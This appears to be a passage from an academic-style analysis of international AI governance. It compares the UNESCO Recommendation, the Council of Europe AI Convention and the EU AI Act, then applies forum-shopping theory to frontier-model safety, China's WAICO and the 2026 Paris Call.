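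- They evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously.
- They assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including risks that come from developing the model.
- They keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They protect both the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

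The AI Act defines systemic risk as risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on a model. The impact may come from the model's reach or from its actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. This definition covers far more of frontier safety than the Convention's does, but it still focuses on Europe. Article 55 does not expressly require providers to assess harm that would occur only in Brazil, although better security for a model's weights would protect Brazilians too.

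The Act also covers only models placed on the European market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from an association of privacy professionals. It leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Internal use can still fall under the Act in some cases. The European Commission describes an exception for a model that its provider has built into its own system for purely internal purposes, but the exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

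The Code of Practice adds detail to Article 55. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* turns the four duties into ten commitments, starting with a written framework that explains how the company will manage systemic risks. Every signatory must consider four risks in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of human control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company may go ahead with a model only if the model stays within the level of risk the company set beforehand. If the risk is too high, the company has to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. The chapter also requires the pre-release reports, protection of model weights and incident deadlines that BCLP and ASIS International described.

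A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55, but has to prove its compliance another way. Once published, a European harmonised standard would carry more weight than the Code, because under Article 55(2) a company that meets the standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers.

The European Commission can fine these providers, but its *General FAQ* says that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

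| | UNESCO Recommendation | Council of Europe Convention | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Soft law | Treaty | Directly applicable law |
| Who can be covered | 193 member states at adoption | Council of Europe members, the EU, states that helped negotiate it, and others by invitation | Companies placing models on the EU market, wherever they are based |
| Status in early December 2026 | Adopted in 2021 | Not in force; the EU had ratified | In force; model rules apply since August 2025 |
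| Highly capable models | No separate category | No separate category | Systemic-risk category, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Testing before release | Recommended for systems that may threaten human rights | Parties must require it "where appropriate" | Required for models with systemic risk |
| Who monitors | Governments themselves, with UNESCO's help | National oversight bodies; parties report to the Conference | The Commission's AI Office |
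| After a breach | No sanction | Negotiation between parties; remedies under national law | Investigation and possible fines |

### How the texts connect in law

The strongest link is between the Convention and the AI Act. When the EU ratified the Convention, it declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors by implementing the AI Act. The declaration, recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database, covers companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. Other EU laws may also contribute, according to the declaration. The EU is therefore meeting a new international obligation largely with a law it had already passed, and the Act's limits, including its focus on the European market, also affect how the EU carries out the treaty.

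Article 27(2) requires parties that are EU members to apply EU rules "in their mutual relations" on matters the Convention covers. They must still respect the Convention's object and purpose and apply it in full with the other parties. If France and Germany were both parties, EU law would govern a question between them, while the Convention would govern the same question between France and Japan. The clause also covers non-EU parties to the extent that EU rules bind them. This could matter for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which adopt much of the EU's market law through the European Economic Area.

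The clause would have little effect for now even if the treaty were in force, because the register lists no EU member state as a separate party. The proposed decision in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) approves the treaty "on behalf of the Union", and Article 216 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes such agreements binding on the member states as well as the EU's institutions. EU law therefore already determines how France and Germany must treat the Convention.

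Other clauses prevent conflicts without ranking the texts. Article 22 lets a party give people more protection than the Convention requires, so the AI Act's stricter duties do not conflict with it. Article 21 preserves existing rights and obligations under other human rights agreements. Article 27(1) lets two parties apply a separate agreement on the same matters, provided that it is not inconsistent with the Convention's object and purpose. Parties can therefore make side agreements on AI, including less strict ones, but not ones that would undo the Convention altogether.

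UNESCO's text has much weaker links to the other two. The Recommendation does not alter states' obligations under international law, so a government could not use it to justify ignoring the Convention. UNESCO also commits to working with other international and regional organisations and to avoiding duplication of other UN bodies' work. The Convention's preamble mentions other organisations' efforts but does not name UNESCO. These passages encourage cooperation but do not provide a shared procedure or a way to settle disagreements.

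Suppose a Canadian company trains a model with three times the threshold amount of computation and sells access to it in Germany. UNESCO recommends that both governments have a procedure for assessing the model's impact. Canada has signed the Convention but not ratified it, so the treaty does not yet oblige it to regulate the company. The AI Act already requires the company to notify the Commission, test the model, mitigate its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. These duties would remain the same even if Canada later ratified the Convention and chose a lenient approach to private companies. The texts apply cumulatively, so satisfying a weaker rule does not remove the obligation to meet a stricter one. If the company sold access only in Canada, however, the AI Act would normally not apply, leaving the Recommendation and Canadian law.

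### Whether the three form a regime complex

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, treat all three texts as parts of a regime complex for AI. They compared 15 AI governance instruments and institutions, scoring membership from 0 (a closed club) to 1 (universal). UNESCO's Recommendation scored 1.00, the Convention 0.40 and the AI Act 0.33. They also scored how developed each institution is, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The order reversed on this measure, with three points for UNESCO's text, four for the Convention and five for the AI Act.

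The pattern is plausible because smaller groups can agree on demanding rules more easily, but the scores are weak evidence about enforcement. The Convention scored four points with only one ratification, and the paper describes every case except China's proposed organisation as "operating". Its index of each text's priorities also combines rights and safety. The Convention and the AI Act therefore score similarly, at −1.5 and −2.0, although only the Act requires tests designed for highly capable models. These measures are useful for comparing membership and institutional machinery, but they don't show whether a regulator can stop an unsafe release.

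Keohane and Victor define a regime complex as a set of connected institutions that govern the same subject without an overall hierarchy. Inside the EU, the Convention and the AI Act do not meet the last condition, so they are closer to a nested regime than to a regime complex. The Court of Justice has long ranked international agreements that the EU concludes above ordinary EU legislation, so the Convention will rank above the Act once the Convention enters into force. In practice the Act will matter more, because it is more detailed and the EU has chosen it as its main means of carrying out the treaty. A company in Paris will look to the Act for its duties, and if the two texts appeared to conflict, the Court could settle the question.

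The EU also has ways to manage overlap among its own laws. Its 2026 amendments let the Commission limit specific AI Act requirements for certain high-risk AI products where another EU law protects people equally well. This power does not cover frontier models, but it shows how one authority in a hierarchy can decide that a rule should give way and must make sure that protection does not fall. No body can manage overlap between UNESCO's Recommendation and the Council of Europe's treaty in this way.

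Outside the EU, no text ranks above the others, although they differ in legal force. The United Kingdom will owe duties under the Convention if it ratifies, but ratification will not make the AI Act part of British law. A state can join the Convention without adopting the Act's computing threshold, its duties on model providers or anything like the AI Office, and it may choose how to deal with private companies. According to De La Feld, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, declared when the treaty opened for signature that the AI Act "goes global", which was an exaggeration.

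Many states will not share even the Convention with the EU. China and India took no part in the negotiations, so they cannot simply sign it. Once the treaty is in force, the Council of Europe can invite such countries to join, but only if every existing party agrees. Of the three texts, only UNESCO's Recommendation covers the Chinese and Indian governments, although companies from both countries must obey the AI Act if they place models on the EU market.

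The three texts therefore form a loose regime complex for AI in general. All three address human rights and risk assessment, and the Convention and the AI Act are legally connected, but UNESCO's text is close to the fragmented end of Keohane and Victor's continuum. The three texts also conflict less than the rules on plant genes do, since a developer can follow all three at once.

The concept fits frontier safety less well because the instruments overlap little there. The Recommendation and the Convention contain general principles that governments could use to regulate frontier models, but only the AI Act specifies what developers must test, secure and report. A government outside the EU can join the Convention, endorse the Recommendation and still have no specific rules for frontier models, so it can neglect these tasks without playing one institution against another.

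## How forum-shopping works and what it has done in other fields

A government that neglects frontier safety because no treaty requires it to act has not shopped for anything. Forum-shopping is a narrower activity that needs four conditions:

1. At least two forums can deal with the same act.
2. They would probably reach different results.
3. The choice between them lies with someone who has an interest in the result.
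4. The other forums accept that result, or cannot undo it.

Carbon offsets show how important the fourth condition is. An offset is a credit for cutting emissions elsewhere. Many private organisations write standards for offsets, so a polluter could look for the easiest one to meet. But Green (2020), in *Blurred Lines*, examined 41 states whose policies provide for offsets and found that only three (Switzerland, the United States and Canada) used private rules in any way for compliance with national regulations. In the other 38, a company might use a private certificate to support a voluntary pledge, but could not use it to meet a legal duty.

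### Alternative forums and cumulative rules

A lenient forum can undercut a strict one only if the two are alternatives, meaning that an actor has to satisfy just one of them. If their rules are cumulative, both sets apply at once.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose two forums have rules on testing AI models, and on a strictness scale from 0 to 10, Forum A's rule scores 2 and Forum B's scores 8. If the forums are alternatives, a developer that wants to save money chooses A and faces the minimum, 2. If both rules apply, it faces the maximum, 8. If governments then create a third forum whose rule scores 1, the developer's burden falls from 2 to 1 where it can choose between forums, but stays at 8 where all the rules apply, and the new forum adds only paperwork.

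A developer subject to several rules is held to the strictest one only if the rules are compatible. If one law requires a developer to publish its test results and another forbids it, the developer has to break one of them and will probably choose the one with the smaller penalty.

Enforcement changes the picture further. The same illustration, with each rule's strictness multiplied by its chance of enforcement, looks like this:

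| | Strictness | Chance of enforcement | Weighted strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum A | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Forum B | 8 | 10% | 0.8 |

A developer subject to both rules now has more to fear from the milder one, unless the chance that Forum B enforces its tougher rule rises above 22.5%. If the developer could choose between the forums, it might choose B, because it could advertise the tougher standard while rarely having to meet it.

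Multiplying the two numbers is crude, since a company will also compare the expected penalty with the cost of obeying. Suppose that obeying B's rule costs 8 million euros and the fine for breaking it is 40 million. With a 10% chance of a fine, the expected penalty is 4 million, so breaking the rule is cheaper, but with a 30% chance it is 12 million, so obeying is cheaper. Forum A does not affect this calculation, so overlap does not make B's rule weak.

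States that are legally bound by several rules at once can also treat them as alternatives when nobody insists on the strict one. Pratt describes research he did with Julia Morse on the use of torture by the United States and Kyrgyzstan. Both countries had joined the UN Convention against Torture, but each claimed to comply with the rules of a weaker institution and said that institution should have jurisdiction instead.

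### When forums offer the same reward

In his 2018 working paper, Pratt models states as customers in a market for cooperation. Each state has a policy it would choose if left alone, between 0 (lax) and 1 (strict). An institution sets a minimum standard and rewards any state that meets it, for example with money, market access or a better reputation. The further a state has to raise its policy, the greater the burden, so it complies only if the reward is worth that burden.

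Suppose states' preferred policies are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A single institution has a standard of 0.6 and offers a reward worth 0.3. States above 0.6 already comply and change nothing. Those between 0.3 and 0.6 raise their policies to the standard, while those below 0.3 don't, because the reward doesn't justify so large a change. The institution therefore changes the policies of 30% of states.

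Now a second institution offers the same reward for meeting a standard of 0.2. Every state above 0.2 can collect the reward without changing anything, so only the 20% of states below that level adjust. The stricter institution may still have many members in good standing, but they would have behaved the same way without it.

Pratt judges a regime by the total policy change it brings about, which can hide a loss. If the second institution's standard is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the states between 0.1 and 0.4 adjust, which is again 30%. The total is unchanged, but a state that prefers 0.5 now stays there instead of rising to 0.6. Such a loss matters more when some states' policies are more important than others', as in frontier AI, where developers are concentrated in a few countries. A safety regime could reform many other countries and still fail if those few stopped adjusting.

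The result changes when stricter institutions offer larger rewards. Pratt gives two reasons why they might. The first is reciprocity. A deeper trade agreement is worth more to each member because the other members also open their markets further. The second is signalling. In election observation, approval from a more demanding observer is worth more to a government because it is harder to get. The Southern African Development Community, a regional organisation, was a less demanding observer when it called Zimbabwe's 2013 election "free and peaceful" despite widespread evidence of misconduct.

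With rewards of this kind, several institutions can change more policies than a single institution can. In the model, they always do when the extra reward for meeting the strictest standard rather than the original one is larger than the basic reward that every institution offers.

### Evidence from elections and development banks

Pratt tested the model on election observers, whose approval varies in value, and on development banks, whose loans are nearly interchangeable. He compared states that gained access to a new institution with similar states that did not, before and after the change. This method allows the two groups to start at different levels but assumes that they would have followed the same trend without the new access.

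Gaining a new election observer was associated with a rise of about 0.24 points on an eight-point measure of election quality, a statistically significant estimate based on 1,901 yearly observations of states. Gaining a new development bank was associated with a rise of 0.039 points in the quality of economic regulation, on an index running from about −2.7 to 2.3. That estimate was based on 796 observations and was not statistically significant.

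The election result is evidence that overlap can do some good, though the effect is modest. A country that was already becoming more democratic might also have attracted new observers, and the matching cannot rule this out. The bank result is less informative. Pratt had predicted either no effect or a negative one, so finding no effect fits his theory but does not show that shopping weakened anything. He also measured countries' economic policies rather than the terms of their loans.

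### When a strict institution gives way

Forum-shopping starts a race to the bottom only if institutions respond by lowering their standards. Pratt mentions that an institution can instead keep its standard and lose business until it barely functions, or offer something its rivals do not.

Development lending is a good place to look for falling standards, because lenders attach policy conditions to their loans and borrowers can seek money elsewhere. A former World Bank vice-president told Pratt that the Inter-American Development Bank had lent to Argentina in the 1980s on conditions the World Bank would not accept. The World Bank did not relax its own conditions in that case.

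Hernandez (2017), in *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, used data on 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that borrowers received 15% fewer World Bank conditions for each percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. This is consistent with borrowers using Chinese aid as leverage to get easier terms from the Bank while still taking its money.

The evidence is mixed. Hernandez found a similar effect for Kuwaiti and Emirati money among better-off borrowers, but it disappeared around 2000. Other researchers have found that Chinese bilateral aid has no effect on how strict the World Bank's conditions are. The number of conditions is also an imperfect measure of strictness, since one demanding condition can matter more than five easy ones.

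Having another lender to turn to helps a borrower less when the lenders coordinate. Clark finds in *Can International Organizations Constrain States?* that lenders cooperate most easily when their most powerful members are geopolitically aligned. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has often worked with European institutions but less often with a Russian-led regional fund. A borrower can therefore play lenders against each other most effectively when their most powerful members are rivals.

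Another limit is that closing off a lenient option may not send countries to the stricter one. East Asia's creditor governments created a regional fund whose work overlapped with the IMF's, but they tied it to IMF rules. Potential borrowers turned to neither the fund nor the IMF. They built up their own reserves instead and pressed for a looser link between the two.

### Trade disputes, where the accuser chooses

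A government that brings a trade complaint wants a rule enforced against someone else, so it has no general reason to seek the mildest forum. In *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, Busch (2007) studied complainants that could file with a regional body, at the WTO or not at all. He argues that they consider both their chances of a favourable ruling and how useful the resulting precedent will be.

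Suppose that Canada wants to challenge an American subsidy but pays a similar one itself. A WTO ruling could help Japan or Brazil bring a case against Canada later, while a regional ruling would affect only Canada's trade within North America. Canada might therefore choose the regional body even if it expected a better result at the WTO. A government that pays no such subsidy might instead go to the WTO to seek a precedent it could use against all its trading partners.

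Busch examined two disputes, one over Mexican brooms and the other over Canadian periodicals. Two cases can show how this reasoning works but not how common it is, though they do make it doubtful that forum-shopping always favours the softest rule.

Davis (2009), in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy*, argues that overlap between trade institutions affects the choice of venue, the negotiation of commitments and their enforcement. Because WTO rules restrict coercive tactics outside the organisation, she argues, the hardest issues tend to end up in WTO negotiations or litigation, while governments settle easier ones bilaterally. This makes forums harder to compare, since a strict forum may have a poor compliance record because it receives the hardest cases.

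### Intellectual property, where governments changed the rules

The dispute over plant genes was part of a wider campaign. In *Regime Shifting* (2004), Helfer described how developing countries and their allies had moved work on intellectual property into the regimes for biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights. The officials and mandates of these regimes were closer to the countries' interests, and the countries used them to question existing rules and write new ones, some binding and some not.

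This was forum-shifting rather than forum-shopping. TRIPS, the WTO's intellectual property agreement, stayed in force and members still had to protect patents, but the shift gave governments new grounds for contesting what the agreement required. A duty can thus weaken while remaining in place. Whether that is harmful depends on the rule, since many people would consider easier access to medicines an improvement.

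Governments do not always plan these moves as a single strategy. *Forum Shopping in the Global Intellectual Property Rights Regime* (De Bièvre and Thomann, 2010) attributes forum-shopping partly to differences in what the parties want and partly to specialisation among government agencies. Specialisation played a role in the plant case, where environment and trade ministries negotiated agreements that partly undercut each other.

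### Deference and hierarchy

Institutions can also reduce shopping by accepting one another's authority. In *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes*, Pratt examined more than 2,000 policy documents from organisations working on counterterrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring. For example, the members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation, a regional economic forum, announced in 2002 that they were carrying out the UN Security Council's resolutions on terrorism instead of writing competing rules.

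Organisations that deferred to each other were more likely to work on separate parts of a problem. This leaves less room for forum-shopping, because a government can't take the same matter to both. Organisations with weaker members tended to defer to those with stronger ones, so deference can spread a rule that powerful states support, whether it is strict or lenient. However, for an average pair of organisations in an average year, only about 6% of one organisation's documents deferred to the other.

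Some regime complexes are more hierarchical than the original definition suggests. Elsig, Kim and colleagues cite research showing that authority varies considerably among them, and argue that complexes become more hierarchical as the links between institutions intensify. In financial regulation, more than 20 bodies set international standards under the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates their work. These bodies also have largely separate responsibilities, which leaves little room for forum-shopping, since a bank cannot avoid an accounting standard by following a securities standard.

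A hierarchy among institutions can also break down if powerful members of the leading institution are unhappy with it and able to go elsewhere. UNESCO dominated international education policy in the 1960s, but rich countries later moved resources to the World Bank and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies, because those bodies suited them better. If no existing institution suits dissatisfied members, they may create a new one, which is called competitive regime creation.

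### Private carbon standards that followed public ones

Private standards for measuring greenhouse gases multiplied after the Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005. *Order out of Chaos* (Green, 2013) identified 30 that operated across borders, 73% of them created between 2005 and 2009. So many standards might compete by being easy to meet. Green mapped which standards recognised which others, either by accepting their credits or by adopting parts of their rules.

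She found that 79% of the offset standards recognised the Clean Development Mechanism, Kyoto's own offset scheme, but the mechanism recognised none of the private standards. A few private standards also became much more prominent than the rest. The offset standards had only about 14% of the possible links between them, so most had converged on a few leaders rather than on one another.

Based on the network and on interviews with five organisations, Green attributes the convergence to two things buyers wanted. They wanted credits that governments might accept later, which favoured compatibility with public rules. They also wanted to avoid the embarrassment of buying worthless credits, which favoured standards with a good reputation. Standards therefore converge when a certificate's value depends on what other people think of it.

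Standards can converge on a common rule that works badly. Many of the Clean Development Mechanism's credits probably did not represent real emissions cuts. Most private offset standards (89%) required outside verification, but Green accepts that verified credits may still fail to deliver the promised cuts.

Pratt (2023), in *Value differentiation, policy change and cooperation in international regime complexes*, reached a less favourable conclusion about forest-related carbon offsets. He treated their certifiers, unlike election observers, as close substitutes and found weak policy change. This is compatible with Green's finding because Green measured whether standards recognised one another, while Pratt measured whether behaviour changed. Standards can recognise one another even if they require little.

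### What would let shopping weaken a safety rule

A developer looking for a forum would resemble a borrower more than a trade complainant, because the rules would apply to its own conduct. It would usually prefer less testing and fewer delays, so it would have a clearer incentive to seek a lenient forum than the governments Busch studied had.

But most safety regulation does not let the company choose. If a country requires tests for every model sold there, a company that has passed an easier test abroad must still pass the local one. Shopping becomes possible when the strict regulator accepts the lenient one's decision in place of its own, for instance under an agreement to recognise each other's safety tests. Such agreements can avoid much duplicated work, but they are safe only if the tests are about equally demanding and each regulator can withdraw recognition when another's standards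 fall.

Recognition is not always necessary, because some acts, such as publishing a model's weights, have effects across borders without anyone's permission. If one country allows publication, another country's strict rule on sales can remain in force without preventing the harm it was meant to address.

Forum-shopping also requires that the lenient forum's approval be worth roughly as much to the developer as the strict one's. If large customers, insurers or governments insist on the more demanding certificate, some developers will seek it even when they have a choice. But those groups must be able to tell which certificate is more demanding. Journalists and voters can watch the same events that election observers judge, while much of the evidence about a frontier model stays with its developer. A strict AI certificate may therefore gain less extra value from its strictness than a strict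 election observer's approval does.

Forum-shopping can also weaken enforcement only where some enforcement exists. If the strict forum never inspects anyone, a developer that leaves it escapes very little. Blaming overlap for the resulting harm would therefore require showing that the strict forum would have acted if the developer had stayed.

Even when rules are cumulative, a company or government can try to weaken them by threatening to go elsewhere. In the earlier illustration, it cannot choose Forum A's 2 over Forum B's 8, but it may persuade B to lower its rule to 5. The threat works only if it is credible and B cares about losing the business. The World Bank exists to lend, so losing a borrower affects its main activity. A safety regulator loses nothing comparable when a developer stays away, but the government that controls its budget and writes its law may worry about losing investment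 and access to technology. The pressure is therefore more likely to fall on lawmakers than on inspectors.

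## How states choose among AI forums

A government that wants to discuss AI rules has many forums to choose from. Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg coded more than a hundred AI governance institutions in a 2025 working paper. Guey and colleagues, who build on that work, summarise it as finding that the field has no hierarchy, is concentrated in Europe and is only weakly divided by function. *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, by Geith, tracks the field's scale, diversity, density and hierarchy from 2015 to 2024. The data end before China's new AI organisation and the Paris Call, both from 2026.

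The weak division of functions among AI bodies matters most for forum-shopping. Unlike the bodies that set financial standards, many AI bodies do similar jobs, so a government that dislikes one can take the same subject to another. The first condition for forum-shopping, that at least two forums can deal with a matter, is therefore easy to meet. But the number of forums is a poor measure of how much real choice a government has over frontier safety, since an institution can work on AI for years without writing a rule that a developer could break.

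### Fifteen instruments compared

Guey and colleagues chose their fifteen instruments and institutions to represent four blocs: Western and like-minded bodies, universal bodies such as the UN, regional strategies from the Global South, and a cluster led by China. They read a public founding document for each and recorded who may join. Some bodies admit only states that share certain values, others select by capability or region, and a few are open to every state.

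To compare priorities, they scored the emphasis each document places on certain principles as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The result can run from −2 to +3. These are some of the scores, alongside those for breadth of membership (out of 1) and institutional machinery (out of 5):

| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Breadth | Machinery |
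|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima Process, a code for developers of advanced AI | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| OECD AI Principles | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| African Union AI strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |

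The four bodies that screen members by shared values average −1.25, and the four open to all states average about +1.1. Guey and colleagues infer that open membership and a development agenda go together. But two of the four open bodies are China's own, and without them the average for open bodies falls to +0.5. The pattern therefore depends on very few cases.

Because of the subtraction, a body that stressed both safety and sovereignty as strongly as possible would score zero on those two items, the same as a body that ignored both. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that an institution is lax about safety. Guey and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They chose the two main axes in advance, have not formally tested whether other coders would give the same scores, and had to judge the Chinese organisation by its stated intentions.

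Of the fifteen, only the AI Act and the Council of Europe's Convention are written to create binding duties about AI. Most of the rest are principles, strategies, declarations and networks, so a government that moves among them is choosing its partners and the issues it emphasizes more than it is choosing a rule.

A government that turns to an alternative forum is forum-shopping if it would have accepted the stricter rule had that forum not existed. Otherwise, it is refusing the rule, and the overlap between forums did not cause the refusal. Nobody can observe what the government would have done, so the evidence has to come from timing, stated reasons and what the government had already refused.

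### Bargaining inside the Council of Europe

The hardest bargaining over the Convention was about whether and how it should cover private companies. The United States, an observer state, led a group of governments that wanted the treaty to bind public authorities and let each party decide whether to extend it to business. The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, wanted it to cover both equally. A draft published in December 2023 still contained competing versions of the clause. In May 2024 the Council of Europe adopted a compromise in Article 3, which lets each party choose how to cover private companies.

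American negotiators stayed in the Council of Europe talks rather than forum-shopping, and there was no rival treaty on AI and human rights for them to join. They had leverage because they might sign nothing, and the Council wanted members from outside Europe.

The concession weakened the rule for everyone, because any party can use the option, as Ukraine has. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified, so the concession has produced a signature but no legal duty.

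Companies selling models in the EU must obey the AI Act anyway, and Norway voluntarily chose the Convention's full obligations. Letting governments choose therefore reduced strictness only for those that would have accepted a compulsory clause but took the softer route because it was available. Ukraine may be one of them, though its declaration alone doesn't show what it would have done without the choice.

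A credible alternative to the Council of Europe's AI convention could still emerge. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, note that states excluded from drafting earlier Council of Europe conventions have refused to ratify them, seeing them as lacking legitimacy, and pushed for a UN process instead. They cite the cybercrime convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. The UN General Assembly adopted its own cybercrime convention in December 2024. China and India, which took no part in the AI negotiations, could make the same argument, although the cybercrime case suggests that an alternative treaty can take decades.

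### The American exit from UNESCO

In July 2025 the US State Department announced that the United States would leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026. The department objected to what it called divisive social and cultural causes, to UNESCO's focus on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and to the admission of Palestine as a member state. It did not mention UNESCO's Recommendation on AI.

Leaving an institution is one form of forum-shifting, but in this case the United States did not move an AI agenda to another forum. It already had little connection to the Recommendation, since it was outside UNESCO from the end of 2018 until 2023 and the member governments adopted the text without it in November 2021.

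The departure also didn't change safety rules. The Recommendation is voluntary, so American developers had no obligations under it before the announcement and have none now. Governments that stayed in UNESCO have been almost as free to disregard it. According to Roberts and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of the states that adopted the Recommendation had worked with UNESCO to implement its policy tools, and the others faced no repercussions. States could therefore ignore the Recommendation without leaving UNESCO or turning to another forum.

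The American exit from UNESCO may do some practical harm, because the agency will lose money that could have helped other governments prepare for AI. But the number of AI forums probably did not cause the exit. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. This suggests that the United States was refusing international control in general rather than looking for a softer forum, since a government looking for one would have named it.

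### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China founded a new forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, and the organisation's aims include making AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

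China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that 38 countries had become founding members and that China had been the first to ratify. According to Xinhua, he described the organisation as still in preparation. He said it would focus on practical cooperation and building capacity in the Global South.

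WAICO looks like competitive regime creation, and Guey and colleagues initially present it that way. Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly rich countries launched in 2020, ask members to share democratic values, but WAICO's proposed design has no such requirement. WAICO also answers a real complaint about the global gap in AI capacity. None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies in Guey and colleagues' sample makes closing that gap a central aim, while six of the other seven do.

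But WAICO is probably not a rival rule-maker. It has announced cooperation and training, but no frontier safety standard that contradicts the AI Act or the Convention. Guey and colleagues think it is best suited to helping developing countries form a common position and take it to larger forums. The UN has not treated it as a competitor either. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres attended the opening and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative China launched in 2023.

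To test their account, Guey and colleagues predicted before the signing that most members would be developing countries absent from the Western-led bodies, that the founding agreement would set no political condition for joining, and that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI. The six founders that Xinhua names, counting China, fit the first prediction, but they are a small part of a list of 38.

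WAICO has not yet lowered any safety standard, because its members did not leave a stricter one to join it. UNESCO's Recommendation applied to Pakistan and Laos before they signed, and it still does. China had no part in negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the Council expelled Russia in 2022. Chinese companies also have the same duties under the EU's AI Act as before.

The reward for joining also matters. In Pratt's model of forum-shopping, a lenient institution does harm by offering the same reward as a strict one for less effort. WAICO seems to offer technology and training, which the AI Act does not, and a state can accept them without leaving any other institution. Better-trained officials might even help a poor country regulate AI.

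Forum-shopping could become possible if WAICO wrote its own tests for advanced models and members began to treat those tests as sufficient, much as the United States and Kyrgyzstan relied on weaker rules about torture. Researchers could then check whether a government cited WAICO's standard when it rejected a stricter one.

### The Paris Call and its absentees

France added another text on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration by governments and companies. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway were the first governments to sign. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists them with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and notes that the declaration was still open to new endorsements.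 A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The Call therefore lacks both of the governments whose companies matter most to frontier safety, but several American companies did sign it.

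The commitments address frontier safety more directly than anything in UNESCO's Recommendation. Signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. Developers also commit to having ways to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use", a stage of development that the AI Act covers only partly.

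Other passages of the Call are much looser. Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in line with existing practices and arrangements. On incident reporting, the signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Call sets no common level of risk at which a developer must stop, and the French safety group CeSIA criticised it as too weak.

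In the Call's compliance clause, signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Because of this wording, a developer in a country with demanding standards has promised more than one in a country with weak standards. The clause is even less clear for American signatories, because their government has not endorsed the Call. Developers could use the clause for forum-shopping if one authority recognised another's weak tests, but the Call does not require any authority to do so.

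Governments published different versions of the text. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas for urgent results. The Dutch version and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) add verification. This addition changes no legal duty, but companies have more reason to resist verification than any other part of enforcement.

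France had a choice of forums. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems, and France was not among the initial signatories, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later it had its own declaration, the Paris Call. A government may prefer a text it hosts because it gains prestige and control over the agenda, even when the text is no softer. The September appeal is credited in the Paris Call as part of its groundwork, so the Paris Call is better understood as an addition to the appeal than as a challenge to it.

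The American absence from the Paris Call looks like refusal. The United States did have a softer arrangement at home. Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle* (2026) reports that leading AI companies signed a "moral" accord at the White House in late September to police themselves. Even without that accord, Washington would still have had the objection to international control that Kratsios had expressed a year earlier. The accord may have made it easier to say no, because the government could point to it as an alternative. It did not release anyone from a binding international safety duty, since the Paris Call contains none.

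### The EU's search for a global pact

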